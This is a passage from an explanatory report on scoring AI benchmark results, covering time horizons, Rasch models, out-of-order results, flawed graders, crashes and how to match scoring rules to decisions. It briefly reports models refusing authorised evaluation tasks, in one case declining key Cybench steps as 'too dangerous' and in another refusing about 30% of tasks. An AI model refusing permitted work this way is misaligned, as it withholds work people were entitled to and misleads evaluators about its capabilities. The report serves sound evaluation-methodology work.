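The researchers trained a separate program for each language model to predict its individual results, using the 18 ratings and the model's past successes and failures. These programs predicted success on new questions better than methods based on the questions' wording, especially for tasks or benchmarks absent from the training data. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, put the accuracy at about 88% for the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

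However, prediction accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. ADeLe's advantage is more impressive on unfamiliar tasks, which it can rate before any model attempts them.

ADeLe and METR's horizon also predict different things. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well curves predicted results on held-out families of long software tasks, given only the tasks' human times. ADeLe's tests mostly used shorter questions and much more information about each one. Neither result shows which method would predict better on the tasks used to test the other.

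An evaluator who must report one number still has to combine the scores for ADeLe's 18 abilities. An average would hide Model B's weakness at searching, and reporting the lowest score would make every model look as weak as its worst skill. ADeLe is more useful for a decision about a particular job, because the job's demands indicate which abilities matter.

### Whether the size of a gap means anything

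People use the time horizon and Epoch's index both to rank models and to say how fast AI is improving. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can support the second use. He says a claim that progress is speeding up needs a scale on which a one-point rise is always the same gain in capability, just as a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature.

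Lewis accepts that benchmarks rank models in roughly the right order, so a model with a higher score is probably better at whatever the benchmark measures. He objects that a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. If a benchmark measured scientific breakthroughs, the first success would transform the world, and a higher success rate would matter less. For a system that flies aircraft, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% might make it usable.

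The mathematics of the Rasch model supports him. If E = exp(θ) and B = exp(*b*), where θ is ability and *b* is difficulty, the model's predicted chance of success becomes

P = E / (E + B).

Three models with abilities θ of 4, 5 and 6 are evenly spaced. On the E scale, they score 55, 148 and 403, so the second gap is 2.7 times the first. Both scales predict the same successes and failures, so no test result can show which spacing is right.

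Each one-unit step on the Rasch scale multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every task, so the unit has a constant and useful meaning as a description of test results. But the same step takes a model from a 1% success rate to 2.7%, from 50% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.6%. We can judge whether those improvements are equally large only by the purpose of the work.

METR has a stronger claim to a meaningful unit, since an hour of human work exists independently of any AI test. If one model has a two-hour horizon and another has a four-hour horizon, the second reaches 50% success on tasks twice as long. METR finds that exponential growth describes the rise in horizons much better than a straight line, with no sign of a slowdown. Lewis's objection applies when someone treats a doubling of task length as a fixed amount of extra capability, but it doesn't refute these statements about task length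 itself.

Nguyen and Fithian argue that because tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They add that difficulty may not rise steadily with task length on tasks longer than METR has tested, where the curve could be flat or steep again. METR itself calls human time a very imperfect stand-in for difficulty to AI models.

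Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting Rasch abilities when the horizon is in doubt. On METR's data, these abilities have almost the same spacing as the horizons from the simpler shared-slope curve, once rescaled. This similarity indicates that the flat stretch doesn't greatly distort the overall trend. However, Lewis's objection would apply equally to gaps in Rasch ability.

Epoch AI treats the gaps between scores as meaningful enough to measure changes in how fast AI is improving. It looked for acceleration in several measures, including its own index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and found it in three. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, but had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch also warns that the acceleration may be limited to programming and mathematics,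 where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

Lewis's argument weakens findings of gradual acceleration more than findings of a sudden change in speed. A gradual acceleration can disappear when the scale changes. For example, the growth of a horizon that doubles every six months accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings. A sudden change is harder to remove, because any smooth stretching of the scale leaves a bend at the same date. The bend could still be misleading if it coincided with a new set of tasks, or with models entering a range where difficulty rises unusually slowly.

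The distinction matters for rules like Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier rate of progress. The company could reach different answers about whether progress has doubled in speed by counting hours, doublings or points on an index, so it has to specify the measure before it sees the results. A rule that applies when a model reaches a particular horizon on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

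## How the rules compare when results are out of order

Models A and B each succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts at the same eight tasks. Their scores under each rule are:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 52.5% | 52.5% | Tie |
| Bayesian average | 51.8% | 51.8% | Tie |
| Hardest task passed at least once | 5 | 8 | B |
| Hardest task passed in most attempts | 4 | 6 | B |
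| No failure below | 4 | 1 | A |
| Repaired success curve, 10% threshold | 5 | 8 | B |
| Repaired success curve, 50% threshold | 4 | 6 | B |
| Repaired success curve, 80% threshold | 4 | 1 | A |
| SaferAI's rank-sum conversion | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Tasks with any success in five (pass@5) | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | B |
| Tasks with five successes in five (pass^5) | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | A |
| Rasch ability | 4.7 | 4.7 | Tie |
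| Rasch with 5% guessing | 4.6 | 4.4 | A |
| Rasch with 5% careless errors | 4.8 | 5.3 | B |
| Rasch with correlated attempts (0.5) | 4.6 | 5.1 | B |
| Two-parameter model, steep slope on task 6 | 4.8 | 5.6 | B |
| Two-parameter model, steep slope on task 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | A |
| Curve with its own slope, 10% point | 5.5 | 9.7 | B |
| Curve with its own slope, 50% point | 4.7 | 4.8 | B |
| Curve with its own slope, 80% point | 4.2 | 1.7 | A |

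B scores higher under ten of these twenty rules, A under six, and they tie under four. Rules that give credit for occasional success favour B, and rules that require dependable success favour A. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the results could justify either ranking.

### Five causes of disorder

Nobody can tell from these scores why B failed task 2. Results can be out of order because of chance, a flawed task or grader, a wrong difficulty label, a model's uneven skills, or failures unrelated to ability, such as refusals and crashes. The table applies each cause in turn to Model A, whose original results are in order. The last column gives the 80% point of a curve with its own slope.

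| Cause | Successes on tasks 1 to 8 | Hardest, at least once | Hardest, majority | No failure below | Any success | Every success | Rasch | 80% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Model A) | 5 5 5 4 2 0 0 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Chance: a lucky success on task 8 | 5 5 5 4 2 0 0 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Flawed grader: rejects every answer to task 1 | 0 5 5 4 2 0 0 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
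| Wrong labels: tasks 2 and 6 swapped | 5 0 5 4 2 5 0 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| Uneven skills: weak on task 2, strong on task 6 | 5 1 5 4 2 3 0 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Crashes: one lost success on each of tasks 1 to 4 | 4 4 4 3 2 0 0 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

**Chance.** A lucky success moves the at-least-once score by three levels and the Rasch ability by only 0.2. Running more attempts helps because out-of-order results caused by luck tend to disappear, leaving those with a lasting cause. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measure the role of luck with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks' success rates. The rest comes from differences between attempts at the same task. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each question in the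 agent benchmark GAIA. On the hardest level the correlation was 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from differences between attempts at the same question.

The same formula gives Model A 0.78 and Model B 0.50, so luck plays a larger part in B's results. But the formula does not use the tasks' order of difficulty. A model that always failed task 2 and always passed task 6 would have no variation between runs, so luck could not explain why it failed the easier task and passed the harder one.

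Averages are also noisy when each task gets one attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The average success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used.

A flawed task or grader can make a score too low or too high, depending on the flaw. A grader that rejects every answer to task 1 lowers A's no-failure-below score to zero and its Rasch ability by 1.0. A grader that accepts every answer to task 8 raises A's majority score from 4 to 8 and its Rasch ability to 5.8.

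Both kinds of error occur in practice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that reject working programs because they are too strict, and others have tests that accept incomplete programs. Leading models nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3%. Even if a model at that rate passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones, so some broken tasks can still be passed. The software around a model can also cause errors. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an official agent for one benchmark had real test examples in its instructions.

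Other models' results can help identify flawed tasks. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound task, so a task where they don't may be flawed. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged questions this way on nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions flagged on a benchmark had evident flaws. Flawed questions can greatly affect rankings. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers corrected or removed bad questions.

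A suspicious pattern of results doesn't show what the flaw is, however. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) rank questions by how closely results on each one rise with results on the others, and leave the diagnosis to human reviewers. Truong and colleagues point out that a benchmark that tests several skills can produce the same warning signs even if none of its questions are bad.

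If the difficulty labels of two tasks are swapped by mistake, the average, the any-success count and the Rasch ability don't change, because A still has 21 successes on tasks with the same set of difficulties. The scores that depend on the order of the tasks change by up to three levels. If only one label is wrong, the Rasch ability changes too. For example, if task 2 really had a difficulty of 6, both A and B would have an ability of 5.4 instead of 4.7. This wouldn't affect the comparison between A and B, but it would affect a comparison with a fixed threshold.

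Difficulty labels are often least reliable for the hardest tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

A wrong difficulty label affects every model's results in the same way, so the evaluator needs results from several models to detect it. The share of models that fail a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty, and *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* argues that the estimate should also depend on how capable those models are. In the invented example, a wrong label can't fully explain B's results, because no ranking of the tasks by difficulty fits both models.

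**Uneven skills.** If B is weak at a skill that task 2 needs, more attempts won't remove the violation, and the transcripts (records of what the model did in each attempt) will contain real attempts that failed. B's score then depends on how many tasks in the test need that skill. Suppose the evaluator adds four equally difficult tasks like task 2, and both models perform on them as they did on task 2. A's Rasch ability rises slightly to 4.9 and B's falls to 2.7, while their at-least-once scores remain 5 and 8.

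*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation on Cybench with ten runs of each of the 40 hacking puzzles. The success rate was unexpectedly low, and the researchers found in the transcripts that the model sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrased them in different ways.

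Refusals can be common enough to change any score. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute review of 6,390 transcripts, in which one model refused about 30% of tasks. If a model refuses 30% of attempts at random on a task it can always do, its chance of succeeding on all five of five attempts falls from 100% to 17%, while its chance of succeeding at least once stays above 99%. If it always refuses the same 30% of tasks, the any-success score falls too, and more attempts don't raise it.

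Correcting a score for crashes is hard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under different memory and processor limits. Going from the strict limits to none cut the crash rate from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the score by six percentage points. But at three times the strict limits, the crash rate fell to 2.1% with no clear change in the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose mainly because the model could use approaches that needed more resources.

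Leaving out crashed attempts can make a model look better than it is. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, 44 fail and six crash when they would have failed anyway, excluding the crashes raises the success rate from 50% to 53%. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) leaves infrastructure failures unscored but reports how many there were, which was 11 of 2,073 runs in one set of experiments. It still counts an agent's invalid commands and exhausted budgets as failures. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) adds a check for runs that finish without a genuine attempt, based on whether the result beats a trivial answer by a set margin. It analyses the variation among genuine attempts separately.

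### Which transcripts to read

An evaluator can't read every transcript, so Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at cases where a model solved much harder tasks but failed easier ones, and at tasks where repeated attempts gave different results. For Model B, that means starting with the four failures on task 2 and the single success on task 8. If the task 2 transcripts contain refusals or crashes, the failures aren't evidence of low ability. If B gave a good answer that the grader rejected, the task needs correcting. If B tried and went wrong, either the task's difficulty was misjudged or B has a real weakness, and other models' results can help show which.

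*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that transcripts need to be read even when tasks and graders improve, because agents solve complex tasks in ways designers can't fully anticipate. Reading a random sample of transcripts also helps, because flaws can occur even when results are in order. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws must read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw to be confident that fewer than 5% contain one. An automated scanner that catches half of flaws must check about 120.

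### Changing one success to a failure

Suppose a transcript shows that B's single success on task 8 was a grading error. B now has 20 successes, and these scores change:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Bayesian average | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| Hardest task passed at least once | 8 | 6 |
| Repaired success curve, 10% threshold | 8 | 6 |
| Tasks with any success | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
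| Rasch ability | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Rasch with 5% guessing | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Rasch with 5% careless errors | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Rasch with correlated attempts | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Two-parameter model, steep slope on task 6 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Two-parameter model, steep slope on task 2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Curve with its own slope, 10% point | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Curve with its own slope, 50% point | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Curve with its own slope, 80% point | 1.7 | 2.0 |

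The other scores stay the same, because one success in five already fell short of a majority, a high threshold and a pass every time.

The correction removes B's lead over A under the version that allows for correlated attempts, where both score 4.6. That version gives much more credit for the first success on a task than for later ones, so losing the only success on a task lowers the score substantially.

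The 80% point is the only score that rises when B's out-of-order success on the hardest task is removed. The fitted curve becomes steeper, with a slope of 0.56 instead of 0.45, which brings the 80% point 0.6 closer to the midpoint. The midpoint itself falls by only 0.3, so B's score for dependable work rises by about 0.3 even though B did worse.

### Formal properties of the rules

Under a monotonic rule, the score never falls when a failure becomes a success. The table compares the main rules on this property and on how they respond to changes in the test, assuming that *k* is fixed and the Rasch difficulties are known.

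| Rule | Monotonic | More attempts per task | Adding harder tasks | One bad task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, pass@k, pass^k | Yes | More precise | Usually falls | Moves the score by at most one task's share |
| Hardest, at least once | Yes | Tends to rise | Can only rise or stay the same | One false pass can give the top score |
| Hardest, majority | Yes | Settles on a value | Can only rise or stay the same | Repeated false passes can give the top score |
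| No failure below | Yes | Settles on a value | No effect unless the model passes every easier task | An impossible easy task can give a score of zero |
| Rasch ability | Yes | More precise | Little change if the labels are right | Moved A by about 1.0 in the examples above |
| Curve with its own slope | No | More precise | Can move either way | Moved A's 80% point by 3.6 |

As an example of the last row, suppose two harder tasks are added and B always fails them. B's 50% point falls from 4.8 to 4.6, but its 80% point rises from 1.7 to 2.1, again because the curve becomes steeper. A steeper curve also lowered METR's 12-hour horizon to nine hours, and the invented Model C's 50% point, when failures on short tasks became successes. Failures on hard tasks can also lower a fitted score. *How to game the METR plot* attributes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's surprisingly low 59-minute horizon to its failure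 on every task of two to four hours.

A monotonic rule can still rank two models in an order that seems wrong. Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues examined a stronger requirement in *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* (2018). Under this requirement, a student should not score lower than another if they answered at least as many questions correctly and those questions were at least as hard when matched from the hardest down. They applied the two-parameter IRT model to 63,498 students who took one form of Chile's university admission test in mathematics. Almost 98% of the students outscored somebody who had done better by this standard. In some cases, the student with the lower score had answered up to 12 more questions correctly.

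This happens because the two-parameter model adds up the slopes of the questions a student answers correctly. If task 2 has a slope of 2 and task 6 a slope of 0.5, an AI model that passes only task 2 scores higher than one that passes only task 6. The no-failure-below rule can break the principle more severely. It gives a score of 1 to an AI model that passes only task 1, and zero to one that fails task 1 but passes the other seven.

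The Rasch model avoids this problem because equal totals always receive equal scores. Truong and colleagues prove the converse, that the success curves must have the Rasch form if attempts are independent once ability is known and the total contains all the information the results give about ability. An evaluator who treats the average as a complete summary of ability therefore assumes that the Rasch model is correct, which is doubtful for results like B's.

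Merging whole benchmarks also makes a benchmark's weight depend on how it is divided. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the fit, even though no result has changed.

### Predicting results on held-out tasks

A score should help to predict what a model will do on tasks the evaluator hasn't used. Suppose A and B face a second set of eight tasks, at levels 1 to 8, and have the same success rates on them as before. A hardest-passed score of 6 predicts success on levels 1 to 6 and failure above. The average predicts 52.5% at every level, and the fitted curves give a separate prediction for each level. The typical errors, calculated as the root mean square in percentage points, are:

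| Score used for prediction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 45 | 36 |
| Hardest task, at least once | 22 | 60 |
| Hardest task, majority | 16 | 39 |
| No failure below | 16 | 53 |
| Rasch ability | 11 | 31 |
| Curve with its own slope | 4 | 28 |

For A, every score that uses the difficulty order beats the average by a wide margin. For B, all three scores based on the hardest task passed are worse than the average, and even the best curve misses by 28 points. The example makes the curve that gives each model its own slope look better than it would in practice, because real results on new tasks would include fresh noise. Among the curves compared in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the one with a single slope shared by all models best predicted results on hidden task families.

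Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, made this kind of prediction their main test of a score. Their dataset, WILD, contains the results of 65 language models on 109,564 questions from 163 tests. They fitted their statistical models to the results of 55 language models. For each of the other ten, they used its answers to a few questions to predict its average success on 112 tests it had not yet taken. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the language models.

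The best method gave each language model one general ability and three more specific ones, and chose each question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, its predictions were off by less than seven percentage points on average. But a method with a single ability predicted about as well when the researchers chose up to 32 informative questions in advance. The extra abilities helped more as the number and variety of questions grew. With 1,024 questions, a separate regression for each test did better than either method.

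These results support using one ability as a rough guide to averages across many subjects. They don't show that it predicts success on individual tasks, where B's weakness matters. Krumdick and colleagues didn't test hardest-passed or any-success scores, and they left reasoning models out of the main analysis.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested a different method on 4,395 language models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. His structured capabilities model estimates five abilities and treats a language model's size as one influence on them, so that size isn't mistaken for an ability. He hid each set of questions in turn and estimated the abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of language models to estimate how those abilities relate to scores on the hidden set, and predicted the scores of the top 20%.

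Kearns's method had a mean squared error of 1.156 on a transformed score, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that also extracts several dimensions from the scores and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. Kearns found no statistically significant difference between the first two. His method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 question sets, and if the two methods were equally good, it would do so on at least that many about 18% of the time by chance. About 70% of its average advantage came from a single set, whose questions describe a person's activities through a day and ask when that person could have done something else. The evidence that test results predict better than model size is much stronger than the evidence for Kearns's way of separating abilities.

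### Matching the rule to the decision

An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability should use an any-success rule on tasks that require that ability, and read the transcript of each success. A 50% horizon or an average is a poor choice because either can be low even if the model occasionally succeeds. The number of attempts matters most when there are no successes. At 95% confidence, five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. Refusals should not count towards the 59, since a criminal may find a way around them.

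The evaluator needs pass^k, a high threshold or a no-failure-below score to certify dependable performance. Model A passed task 1 five times out of five, but its true success rate could still be as low as 55%. Showing that the rate is above 95% would take 59 successes in a row. Crashes should count as failures if customers would experience them too. An average over the whole test is risky here, because a company could buy Model B and use it mainly for work like task 2.

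For tracking progress, a Rasch ability or a time horizon with a shared slope has the best combination of properties, because it is monotonic, uses every attempt and can adjust for changes in the tasks. The adjustment matters when results are missing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that rankings by average got worse as more results were missing and tasks differed more in difficulty. Even a few missing results can affect a close comparison. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested two models. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

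Progress tracking and diagnosis need different test designs. With *N* tasks and *T* attempts at each, Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of the average as

σ_b²/*N* + σ_w²/(*NT*),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same task. For a fixed total of *NT* attempts, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as tasks are added. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts, 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. But four attempts are too few to tell whether one particular violation is luck. An evaluator can start with many tasks and a few attempts at each, then run extra attempts where the order breaks. The extra runs should stay out of the main score, since the evaluator chose those tasks because of their results.

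### Reporting two scores

These decisions depend on different information about the same model, which is the main argument for reporting two scores. One should describe the best the model can do, and the other what it does dependably. For example, an evaluator could report the hardest task with a checked success and the highest level at which the repaired success curve is at least 80%. Model A would then score 5 and 4, and Model B would score 8 and 1. The evaluator can calculate both scores from existing results, without further testing.

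Reporting three more things makes the two scores much easier to interpret. Success by level shows B's gap at task 2, which can't be identified from either score. Readers also need the number of attempts, because the best-case score tends to rise with every extra run. The count of order violations, zero out of 16 for A and four out of 16 for B, shows why readers shouldn't assume that B can do everything below its best level.

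Officials who need a single number can have one for each capability threshold, as long as the evaluator specifies the score and the number of attempts in advance. A threshold for dangerous ability would use B's score of 8, and a requirement for dependable work would use its score of 1. Their average, 4.5, describes neither what B can do occasionally nor what it can do reliably.
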